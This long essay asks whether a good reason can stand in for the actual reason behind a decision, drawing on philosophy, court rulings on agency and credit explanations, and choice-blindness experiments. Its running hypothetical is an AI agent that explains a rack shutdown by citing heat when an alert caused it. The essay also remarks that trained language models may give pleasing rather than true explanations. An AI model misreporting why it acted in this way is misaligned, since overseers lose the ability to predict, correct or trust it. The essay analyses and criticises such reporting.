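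A computer can fail in a similar way. Imagine that a high temperature reading crashes the data-centre agent, which then restarts and cuts power to the rack by default. The heat was a good reason to shut the rack down, and it caused the shutdown, which would not have happened without it. But the heat was not the agent's reason for shutting the rack down. An operator who assumed it was could still predict the agent's behaviour correctly until somebody fixed the bug.

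Jonathan Dancy offers an influential alternative, which Maria Alvarez describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. For Dancy, a person's reason is what they take to be the case, not their state of mind. When someone takes an umbrella because it is raining, the rain is their reason and also makes taking the umbrella a good idea. He argues that if reasons were mental states, nobody could act for a good reason, because it is the rain that favours taking the umbrella. The belief only makes it possible for the rain to be someone's reason.

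This view has difficulty explaining actions based on false beliefs. On this view, Othello's reason for killing Desdemona is that she has been unfaithful. But she has been faithful, and most philosophers hold that something that isn't so cannot explain anything. Dancy at first denied this. In 2014 he proposed instead that the explanation is the fact that Othello killed her *for the reason that* she was unfaithful, which can be true even though she was faithful. This avoids explaining the killing by a falsehood, but it relies on the phrase that Davidson wanted to explain. If someone has two reasons for an action, we still don't know what makes one of them the reason for which they acted.

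Davidson requires that the reason caused the action, and Dancy requires that the agent acted in the light of it. The data-centre agent ignored its temperature reading, so the rising temperature was not its reason on either view, however good a reason it was.

### Three kinds of reason

Alvarez distinguishes normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. A normative reason is a fact that favours an action. For example, a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, which favours the tax. A motivating reason is what the person takes to favour the action and acts on, as when John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. An explanatory reason helps to explain the action, but the person need not have weighed it. Othello's jealousy helps to explain why he killed Desdemona, though he did not think it favoured killing her.

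A good reason can justify a decision without having motivated anyone to make it. Ministers might tax sugary drinks because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar ones. The effect on obesity could still justify the tax, but it would not be why they imposed it.

The actions of an AI system have explanatory reasons, such as the alert. Normative reasons raise little difficulty either, since overheating favours a shutdown whether a person or a machine carries it out. Motivating reasons are harder, because the system would have to take something, in some sense, to favour what it does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) sets two conditions for a language model to have beliefs and desires, namely internal representations and robust dispositions to act. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that many functionalists count it as evidence that a system has beliefs and desires if these explain its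 behaviour well, while representationalists also require suitable internal states, however complex the behaviour. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that weak responsiveness to reasons does not require superior intelligence, and that current language models arguably show some already.

The operator can rule out the temperature reading as the system's reason without settling the philosophical question, because a motivating reason must at least affect what the system does, and the reading had no effect.

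In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask which kind of reason explanations of AI should be modelled on. In their example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. The bank offers to show her the network's ten layers and roughly 150,000 connections, but she can learn nothing useful from them. Cappelen and Dever hold that Lucie is entitled to a justifying reason. They leave open whether a theory of AI explanation should borrow from existing theories of motivating or explanatory reasons, or start afresh.

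Cappelen and Dever also argue that studying a network's internal structure is the wrong way to look for its reasons, because people have always explained and justified their actions without knowing how their brains were wired. That is true, but it shows only that people can give reasons without neuroscience, not that they acted on the reasons they gave. Cappelen and Dever are more convincing about meaning. The number 550 is a credit score because of how people trained and use the system, and nobody would discover that from the weights. But which facts about Lucie lowered her score does depend on the weights.

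### Zerilli's case for justifying explanations

Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that an explanation can often justify a machine's decision without describing the computation behind it. He considers only explanations that help people assess whether a decision was justified, and he focuses mainly on neural networks trained on labelled examples, such as networks that score prisoners' risk of reoffending.

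Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over a human job, its decisions should meet the same standard of explanation as a person's, unless there is some special reason to ask for more. When a parole board explains a decision, for example, we accept an account of what its members believed and were trying to achieve. He adds that brains and neural networks are opaque in much the same way, because in both so many processes interact that a full description would be unintelligible.

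Zerilli then defends such accounts for their brevity and their ability to predict behaviour. A council that bans tall buildings could in principle give residents scans of its members' brains, but residents learn more from hearing that the council wanted to protect recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary. Because these accounts predict behaviour, they can also be checked. Zerilli says that to know why someone acted, we have to know that the cited factors were in fact operative. He takes this to mean that we could reliably predict the same outcome from them if events were replayed.

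Next, Zerilli has to show that talk of beliefs and desires suits a machine. He relies on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of treating something as a rational agent to predict it. One could predict a chess computer's moves by calculating the flow of electrons or working through millions of lines of code, but it is much easier to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and then look for its best moves. Zerilli needs only something in the machine's behaviour that plays the same role as beliefs, and he does not claim that machines literally have them.

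Finally, Zerilli applies the strategy to a network that assigns risk scores to prisoners. He treats assigning the scores as its goal, and treats the facts it receives about a prisoner and the generalisations it has learned as its beliefs. One such generalisation might be that offenders are high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence rates above 8 on a scale of 10. Anyone who knows this rule can predict a low score for an 18-year-old whose offence rates 7, and can ask whether the rule is fair. Zerilli concludes that this kind of account will often be sufficient, even if it is highly idealised.

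He allows exceptions. Engineers need deeper explanations to fix malfunctions. People may also know a system's reason but not how to interpret it, as when a model finds that pneumonia patients with asthma recover better than others. Hospitals had probably treated the asthmatic patients more aggressively.

Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, is more cautious about words like "want" and "believe". He accepts that when Lee Sedol played Go against the program AlphaGo, he could predict its moves only by asking what a rational opponent would do. But AlphaGo contains no structures that correspond to wants or beliefs, and Bridewell thinks that using these words loosely hides how little they explain. To intend something, for example, involves committing to a plan and monitoring progress, so someone who hears that a system "intends"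 to protect a rack may expect it to try another method if the shutdown command fails.

### From one decision to the next

The most serious objection to accepting a good reason in place of the actual one is that it may justify one action without helping us predict the next. For example, a rack's heat could justify what an agent did even if the agent had decided by tossing a coin.

Zerilli's demand for prediction rules out the coin but not a factor that merely accompanies the cause. The explanation "The agent believed the rack was overheating and wanted to protect it" is brief, has the right structure and fits 95% of the log. In a replay of the episode, the heat and the alert would both recur, so the heat would again predict the shutdown. By this test the heat was operative, even though the agent would have left the rack running if the alert had been muted.

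Zerilli accepts a similar result elsewhere. He imagines a risk model that uses criminal history and age, which are both correlated with race, and an explanation that wrongly cites race. He calls the explanation somewhat misleading, but valuable if it predicts the scores. It would alert people to a real disparity, but a prisoner who believed it would wrongly expect someone of another race with the same age and record to get a different score.

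Cappelen and Dever use an example to show why a past correlation may not extend to new cases. Developers train a stop-sign detector on photographs with and without stop signs. The detector learns to respond to some property that most of the photographs with stop signs have and most of the others lack, and this property may be too complicated for anyone to state. A few bits of coloured tape, which a human driver would ignore, can then make the detector miss a sign. Cappelen and Dever conclude that success in training gives no reason to rely on the detector in new cases. That seems too strong, because success on new photographs of the same sort is some reason to expect success on others like them, though it is a poor guide to signs with tape on them.

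Language models that explain people's decisions raise the same problem. The position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between predicting a choice, writing a plausible rationale for it and identifying what produced it. A system that does the first two may be only "a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator". A plausible rationale is evidence that a model can write rationales, but it does not show that the model has found what produced the decision. Even reasoning text that helps a model predict choices may not match how people made them.

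Wang writes about human decisions, but the argument also counts against Zerilli's view, since a predictor and a narrator could together produce a brief account that predicts behaviour. Wang recommends checking whether weaker systems of this kind would pass the same evaluation. In the data centre, a second language model could read a log of temperatures and shutdowns, with the alerts left out, and write a reason for each shutdown. Like the agent, it would write that the temperature was rising. The second model has no information about how the agent works, so if its reasons are as convincing and predict as well as the agent's, neither quality can show that the agent's own answer is correct. Researchers can, however, rerun an AI agent's decision with one input changed, which they cannot do with a person's.

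Zerilli could reply that he wants to assess decisions, not forecast them. But we can check whether the rack should be off with a thermometer, without any explanation of the agent. To judge whether the agent decided well, we need to know what it responded to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a similar distinction between justifying an action and justifying the person who performs it. Suppose a host serves guests a cake without knowing that it is poisoned or that they mean to kill his family. Poisoning them may have been the right thing to do, but he can take no credit for it.

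### What each purpose needs

So whether a good reason is enough depends largely on whether the person asking wants to know about the rack or the agent. Suppose the agent's answer is true and sufficient, meaning that the danger to the hardware outweighed every reason against a shutdown, including customers' unfinished work.

An operator deciding whether to leave the rack off then has what they need. They can check the temperature on another sensor, and a passing technician could have given them the same reason. But they have to weigh the customers' work themselves, because an agent that responds only to alerts has not done so.

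A good reason is also enough for teaching someone to run a data centre. A trainee who hears that overheating racks should be shut down learns something true, even if the agent acted for a different reason.

Whether a good reason is enough for a customer who lost work depends on the complaint. If the customer says that the rack should have stayed on, the heat is a full answer. But if the customer suspects that the agent shuts down small customers' hot racks and leaves large customers' running, the heat would justify this shutdown without addressing the suspicion. To address it, the company would have to show how the agent treats racks that differ only in who rents them.

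Someone who wants a different result next time needs to know the actual cause. Suppose Lucie's income is too low for the mortgage, which is a sufficient reason to refuse it, but SmartCredit lowered her score because she follows fans of French film on Twitter. If she is told only about her income, she finds a better-paid job, applies again and gets the same score.

People also need to know the actual cause to predict what the agent will do and to decide whether to give it more authority, since that means trusting it with many future decisions. Bridewell remarks that if someone knocked over a cup every time they reached for a book, we might suspect that the book was an excuse. He concludes that agents should describe their intentions accurately if others are to keep trusting them.

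Engineers need to know the actual cause of a decision even when the decision was good. After a justified shutdown nothing seems broken, so an engineer who believes the agent was responding to the heat has no reason to investigate, and the agent's total dependence on the alert, which is a fault, goes uncorrected.

Responsibility involves both questions. The good reason can show that the company did the customer no wrong by shutting down the rack, but not that the agent's designers did their job well, since they may have been lucky, like the host with the cake.

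### When the good reason was part of the cause

Many decisions have more than one cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone hoovers early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. If they mention only the lack of time, what they say is true, but a listener might wrongly expect them to hoover later on days when they are free. Davidson noted that what people later call *the* reason was often one of many considerations at the time.

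Suppose the data-centre agent does respond to temperature after all. It might shut down a rack only if it is hot and has an alert, so removing either factor would keep it running. "It was hot" would then be a true but incomplete explanation. Alternatively, either factor might be enough by itself. If both were present, removing one would change nothing, and an operator who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The operator would have to remove both together to see an effect.

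Some causes may also matter more than others. Language-model agents do not always behave the same way in the same situation, so the table gives the probability that a hypothetical agent shuts down a rack.

| Rack | Alert silent | Alert sounding |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 70% |
| Hot | 15% | 90% |

Heat raises the chance of a shutdown by 10 percentage points when the alert is silent and by 20 when it is sounding. The alert raises it by 65 points for a normal rack and 75 for a hot one. "I shut it down because the temperature was rising" now cites a real cause, but an operator who relied on it would expect the agent to protect hot racks when the alert is silent, which it does only 15% of the time. Muting the alert once would no longer be a sufficient test, because the agent might shut down the rack anyway. The operator would have to repeat the trial many times and compare the shutdown rates.

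One factor can also work through another. People choosing among identical items tend to pick the one on the right and then praise its quality. The encyclopedia entry reports the suggestion that the position made the item seem better, and that people's reason for choosing it was still that it seemed better. Similarly, an alert might lead an agent to give more weight to a temperature reading. Wang asks that any account with several factors specify how they are related, for instance whether they are rivals, joint contributors or steps in a chain. Otherwise, adding factors only makes the account harder to test.

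Leaving out a second cause matters little if it was harmless and the good reason would have produced the same decision alone. It matters more if the second cause should have played no part, such as the size of the customer's contract. Suppose the rack was so hot that the agent would have shut it down whoever the customer was. The bias made no difference in this case, but when the next rack is only slightly warm, the agent may shut it down or leave it running because of the size of the contract.

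### What "because" implies

The heat did set off the alert, but the sentence "I shut the rack down because the temperature was rising" could still mislead an operator because it implies that the agent responded to the temperature.

Avoiding the word "because" hardly helps, since a fact stated in answer to "Why did you do that?" is taken as an explanation. Davidson pointed out that people often give their reason by stating a fact that would also justify the action, such as "You stepped on my toes" or "The paper said it was going to snow". The agent in the original example did the same when it said only that the temperature was rising.

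An agent can mislead in this way without any motive to deceive. Zerilli assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives, so people can accept their reasons in good faith. That assumption is reasonable for a network that only assigns risk scores, but less safe for a language model that writes its own explanations, because people like good reasons and developers may have trained the model to give answers that people liked.

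Labelling the answer helps more. "Justification: the temperature was rising" does not state what the agent responded to, just as a lawyer defending a client's decision does not claim to report what the client was thinking. This is an honest and complete answer for an operator who asked whether the rack should be off, but an operator who asked what made the agent act may not notice that it answers a different question. The label is also easy to lose, and an operator telling a colleague about the incident may well say "the agent shut it down because of the heat".

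If the developers know the cause, the agent can give both the cause and the justification: "An alert triggered the shutdown. The temperature was also rising, which justified it." The operator can use the first sentence to decide how far to trust the agent and the second to decide what to do about the rack. If nobody knows the cause, the agent can say so and then offer the justification. Many operators would find this answer less satisfying than one that mentions only the heat, but it gives them a reason to mute the alert and see what the agent does.

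## What courts and regulators accept as a reason

Courts have long had to decide whether an official act can be justified by any good reason or only by the reason the official had. In the United States, this depends largely on who acted. A court will uphold an act of Congress for a reason Congress may never have considered, but it will judge a government agency's action only by the reason the agency gave.

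### Reasons that Congress need not have had

When someone challenges a federal statute for treating similar people differently, a US court usually applies rational-basis review. It upholds the statute if any conceivable set of facts would make the distinction rational. Laws that distinguish people by traits such as race, or that restrict fundamental rights, face stricter tests.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied rational-basis review to satellite television in *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993). A 1984 statute required cable operators to obtain a local franchise, but exempted systems that served only commonly owned buildings and did not use public rights of way. A company that put a dish on one roof and ran wires to the neighbouring buildings therefore needed a franchise if the buildings had different owners, but not if one landlord owned them all. An appeals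 court could not think of a reason for the difference and asked the Federal Communications Commission for one. The commission replied that it knew of none beyond those one of the appeal judges had suggested.

The Supreme Court found two possible reasons. The first was that tenants who share a landlord may need less protection, because the landlord can bargain with the operator for all of them. The second was that where the buildings have different owners, the first company to install a dish might gain a monopoly, because it can add each neighbour for the price of a few feet of cable, while a rival would have to buy its own dish. The Court conceded that the assumptions behind these reasons might be wrong, and it called it "constitutionally irrelevant" whether either reason had actually motivated Congress.

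Rational-basis review is more permissive than the substitution philosophers have debated, in which heat can justify a shutdown only if the rack really was hot. Under rational-basis review, it would be enough that the rack might have been hot, and a customer who challenged the shutdown after losing work would also have to rule out every other conceivable reason. Justice Stevens agreed with the result in the television case but called this kind of review "tantamount to no review at all".

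The Court argued in defence that legislatures need not give reasons, and that judges would threaten a legislature's independence by demanding evidence for its reasons. A body with hundreds of members may also have no single reason for passing a law. So judges accept invented reasons for statutes to leave the choice to Congress, and their acceptance is no sign that the reasons are good.

### The reason given at the time

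Agencies get less freedom. *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned the reorganisation of a utility holding company. While the Securities and Exchange Commission was reviewing successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares. Under the proposed plan, these would have helped give them more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The Commission found no fraud, but it made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

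The Court found that the courts had laid down no such principles. The Commission then made a better argument, that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation and that its own long experience of such cases justified a strict rule. The Court agreed that the Commission could have acted against such abuses based on that experience. But the Commission had not given that reason when it made the order, so the Court could not uphold the order on that basis.

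An appeals court, by contrast, affirms a lower court's judgment if the result is right, even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. The Supreme Court explained that Congress had entrusted some policy judgements to the Commission alone, and that a court supplying the missing reason would be making those judgements itself. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, likewise argues that the rule reflects more than distrust of agency lawyers.

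Justice Black dissented because he thought the Commission's grounds were clear enough and the majority was merely asking for more words. Later events partly supported his view, since the Commission ruled against the managers again and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling in 1947. But this time the Commission itself had made the judgement that its lawyers had earlier tried to supply.

*Chenery* stops an agency from substituting a better reason after its decision, but it does not require the original reason to be sincere. An agency could comply by recording a respectable but false reason when it decides. An AI agent that logged "temperature rising" just before each shutdown would also comply, even if it ignored the temperature.

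### A reason that played no part

The Supreme Court faced that possibility in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court held that the decision was reasonable on the evidence before him and that he had reasonably explained it, which would have been more than enough if Congress had made the decision.

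But the case had produced more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. They showed that Ross began working towards the question about a week after taking office, and they contained no hint that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, and saw his job as finding "the best rationale". The director tried to get a request for citizenship data from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office within the Department of Justice, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division expressed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff then helped with its letter of request, and the Justice Department declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

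Five of the nine justices concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and the Court sent the decision back to the agency. Days later, the government announced that the census form would not include the question (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

The justices could not rerun the decision without the voting-rights request, so the documents were the best available evidence of what would have happened. An official who looks to two other offices for a request before finding a third would probably have acted on a request from any of them, so the particular reason made little difference. The Court rejected the stated reason without identifying the real one.

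The Court said that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason simply because the agency also had unstated ones, since political considerations routinely influence policy. If the data-centre agent had responded to both the heat and the alert but mentioned only the heat, its answer would probably pass this test.

Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that opponents of any policy can easily allege a hidden motive, and that courts would face endless searches for evidence. The majority seems to have shared some of this worry, because it said judges should rarely review such an extensive record. Courts therefore do not scrutinize most stated reasons in this way.

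### The logic actually applied

European law is stricter for automated decisions about individuals. The main case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

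The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was false. It pointed out that the right would be worthless if companies could answer with incorrect information, and asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand either. The right exists mainly so that people can give their view of a decision and contest it, which requires understanding how it was made. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex.

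An intelligible but inaccurate explanation should also fail. The judgment does not say this explicitly, but the words "actually applied" are hard to read any other way. The Court added that if the real profiling had produced a different result from the equal weighting, the agency would have to explain how it had reached the real result, even though equal weighting was easy to understand.

The two requirements allow simplification, since a concise account of a complex system has to leave things out. At a minimum, the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used. An explanation could therefore probably round the weights, but if the system had used her address, the explanation would have to include it. This is similar to the philosophers' condition that an idealised explanation must still name a factor that contributed to the outcome.

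The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if CK's data had been different. This would be a report of a counterfactual test, but the company would choose which changes to report. It could truthfully tell CK that she would have passed with a higher income, without mentioning that she would also have passed with a different address.

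Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a separate right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The judgment in CK's case interprets only the GDPR and a directive on trade secrets, so it does not settle how accurate those explanations must be.

### Why the loan was refused

American lenders have had a similar duty for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to include the principal ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on Regulation B requires reasons that accurately describe the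 factors "actually considered or scored". A lender may not tick the closest reason on the standard form if the real one is not listed.

The commentary requires a lender to give the true reason even when it makes no sense to the applicant. If a scoring system counted the age of the applicant's car, for example, the lender must say so. The rule puts correctness ahead of satisfaction. In the invented case of Lucie, a US lender that refused her because she followed fans of French film would have to tell her that. It could not cite her low income instead, even if that would have been a good reason.

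But a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An applicant told that the reason was "age of automobile" still doesn't know whether a newer car would have helped, or how much newer it would have to be. They would learn this from the kind of statement the European court suggested.

In the 2022 circular, the CFPB applied these rules to complex algorithms. It said that lenders may not use a model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. It added in a note that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) dealt with lenders that use AI and rely on the standard form's reasons when these are inaccurate.

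The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau said it wanted to reduce the burden of compliance and was cutting back its enforcement. It also objected that much of its guidance went beyond the law, but it did not say this of either circular specifically, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

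Withdrawing guidance does not change the regulation. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings does not list notices of refusal among the amendment's three main subjects. The duty to state the actual principal reasons therefore appears to stand in late 2026. Liput (2026), in the trade article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the bureau issued a new circular on complex algorithms, 2026-03, in May 2026. Its number and content are so close to those of the withdrawn circular 2022-03 that the report may be mistaken.

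The amendment may make a true reason less useful to the person who receives it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that, from 21 July 2026, the regulation no longer refers to disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever its purpose. The firm adds that courts may disagree with the bureau's reading of the Act. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rental and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. An applicant might now learn that her rental history was the real reason she was refused credit, and find it harder to challenge the use of rental histories. That month, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect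 loan applicants* (2026) reported a complaint by the campaign group Better Markets that a bank regulator's AI guidance ignores the risk of algorithms refusing credit without clear reasons.

### What the true reason is for

Lawmakers and courts require the true reason when someone needs to use it. CK needs it to contest her rating. American applicants need it to correct a mistake in their records or improve their chances next time, and Congress also hoped that having to explain refusals would make lenders less likely to discriminate. Judges need an agency's reason to check that it used the power Congress gave it. Rational-basis review serves none of these purposes, since the court asks only whether Congress could have had a rational basis for the law.

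Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt that explanations of AI can serve the same purposes as reasons given by human decision-makers. In their view, explanations to the people affected mainly bolster the decision-maker's authority, by making decisions easier to accept, and could do more harm than good. They also argue that the law demands reasons largely because having to give them makes human decision-makers more careful, and a model does not become more careful because someone will explain its output later. That is true of the model, but a person still chooses it, and a lender barred from using models it cannot explain has a reason to pick a different one.

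None of these rules is evidence that the explanations people receive are accurate. Dun & Bradstreet already had a duty to give CK meaningful information when it told her about equal weighting. A refused applicant sees one letter about one decision and cannot rerun the model with a factor changed. A lender that relies on a surrogate model may not know that its letter omits a factor.

The Vienna court's expert had proposed that the agency let CK check by giving her the formula, her own values and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt that list as the standard. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An official with the formula could recalculate the score and compare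 it with the explanation, but the judgment does not require anyone to do this.

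## Psychological experiments on how people give and judge explanations

A duty to state the true reason for a decision achieves little if the person who made it doesn't know the reason. Psychologists have tested whether people know why they made a choice, usually by influencing the choice in a way the person wouldn't suspect and then asking about it. Other experiments have examined what makes an explanation seem good enough to the listener.

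### What people say about their own choices

In the best-known test, reported by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers suggested it.

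Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had established did not help. All of these people said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord had played no part.

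People can also say that something influenced them when it had no effect. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 152 students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact.

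Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice may be judging which factors would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than remembering how they made it. The sheerness of a stocking is a plausible reason for liking it, but its place on a table is not. On this view, people are often right about their reasons, but only when the plausible cause happens to be the actual one, and an outsider would identify them just as accurately.

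Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five things, including whether the applicant had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each factor had influenced them. Outsiders who never saw a file guessed how such factors would influence their own ratings. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For ratings of how much the readers liked her, their reports correlated at −0.31 with the actual effects, so they tended to be wrong. On every rating, readers and outsiders largely agreed.

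These figures compare averages. Each woman read one version of the file, so nobody could measure how much the coffee influenced her in particular, and a reader who was right about her own unusual reaction would have looked wrong. Similarly, about a quarter of people in the stocking study would have chosen the right-most pair even if position had no effect, so some of those who denied its influence were presumably correct.

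Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, also question whether position itself was the relevant cause. People may have compared the stockings one after another from left to right. If this made the last pair seem softer, someone who said "it seemed softer" described the final step correctly but left out its cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that introspection, the observation of one's own mind, concerns only the process. This may defend introspection, but a shopkeeper who wants to predict which pair will sell tomorrow still needs to know about position.

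Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They accepted that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They also said their studies did not show that people could never be accurate.

### Defending a choice one did not make

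In the stocking study, nobody could prove that any one shopper's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do this for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% in total, including those they mentioned only afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

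People gave some reasons that could not have been true when the photograph they had chosen was swapped for another, such as having chosen a woman for her dark hair when the original choice was blonde. Raters who did not know which photographs were swapped found that people explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. They concluded that ordinary people may confabulate, or sincerely give reasons that are not the actual ones. They also raised the more radical possibility that people invent their reasons for real choices too.

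The two sets of reasons were so similar that a listener could not have separated true reasons from false ones by how they sounded. Jacovi and Goldberg made the same point about people who judge an AI system's explanations by reading them. The similarity doesn't establish that people also gave false reasons for the choices they had actually made. A person who chose a face for its smile, and received the right photograph, may have reported the reason correctly.

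The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. Hall and colleagues (2010) had people try two products and choose one, then secretly switched the containers. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

But people can notice a swap without mentioning it. In the first experiment of *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and eight times the screen then showed the one they had rejected. They objected to 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs again, and they identified 84% of the swapped ones with few false alarms. In total, they detected 92% of the swaps either during the experiment or afterwards. The 84% is weak evidence on its own,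 because people who have just learned about the swaps may be able to work out where they occurred. However, 30 of the 41 had brought up the swaps before the researchers explained them, and people's pupils widened even at swaps they did not report. Ten participants never objected during the experiment, but nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested the role of trust. Halfway through a similar task, 53 of their 77 students saw a fake Windows error, which an actor playing the researcher fixed either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. Before the error, all groups detected between 11% and 15% of swaps. At the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the unskilled researcher detected it, against 11% of those who had met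 the confident one. By the last swap, the difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. Help with remembering a choice may matter more than doubt about the researcher. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, people detected 80% of swaps after an expert interviewer had guided them through describing their choice.

Much choice blindness may therefore come from politeness, or from a reasonable belief that photographs do not change by themselves. This suggests that people are less ignorant of their own minds, but it doesn't make their explanations more reliable. Eight of the ten silent participants in the 2025 experiment said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen, and a listener would have heard an ordinary explanation.

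### How accurate ordinary reports are

Tricks can show that people are sometimes wrong about their reasons, but not how often. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy in undisguised choices in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, a set of five studies with 1,144 participants. In the main task, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. One standard model of such choices gives each home a value

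V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where x₁ is how well the home does on the first attribute, w₁ is how much the person cares about it, and so on. The researchers worked out each person's weights from their choices and compared them with the weights the person reported afterwards. They allowed for people who used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute, which earlier studies had often ignored.

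The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for choices between films. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, puts the usual range for such correlations at 0.40 to 0.70, so the results for homes are unusually high. 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of only 0.44 for homes. People were less good at describing how they had combined the attributes than at reporting the weights. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

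Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett's comparison with outsiders, but got a different result. Each outsider saw all of one person's choices and could earn money by describing that person's weights accurately. The people who had made the choices still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. They evidently knew something that outsiders did not infer from the choices and common sense. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably came from introspection, though they cannot rule out other private knowledge, such as memories of past choices.

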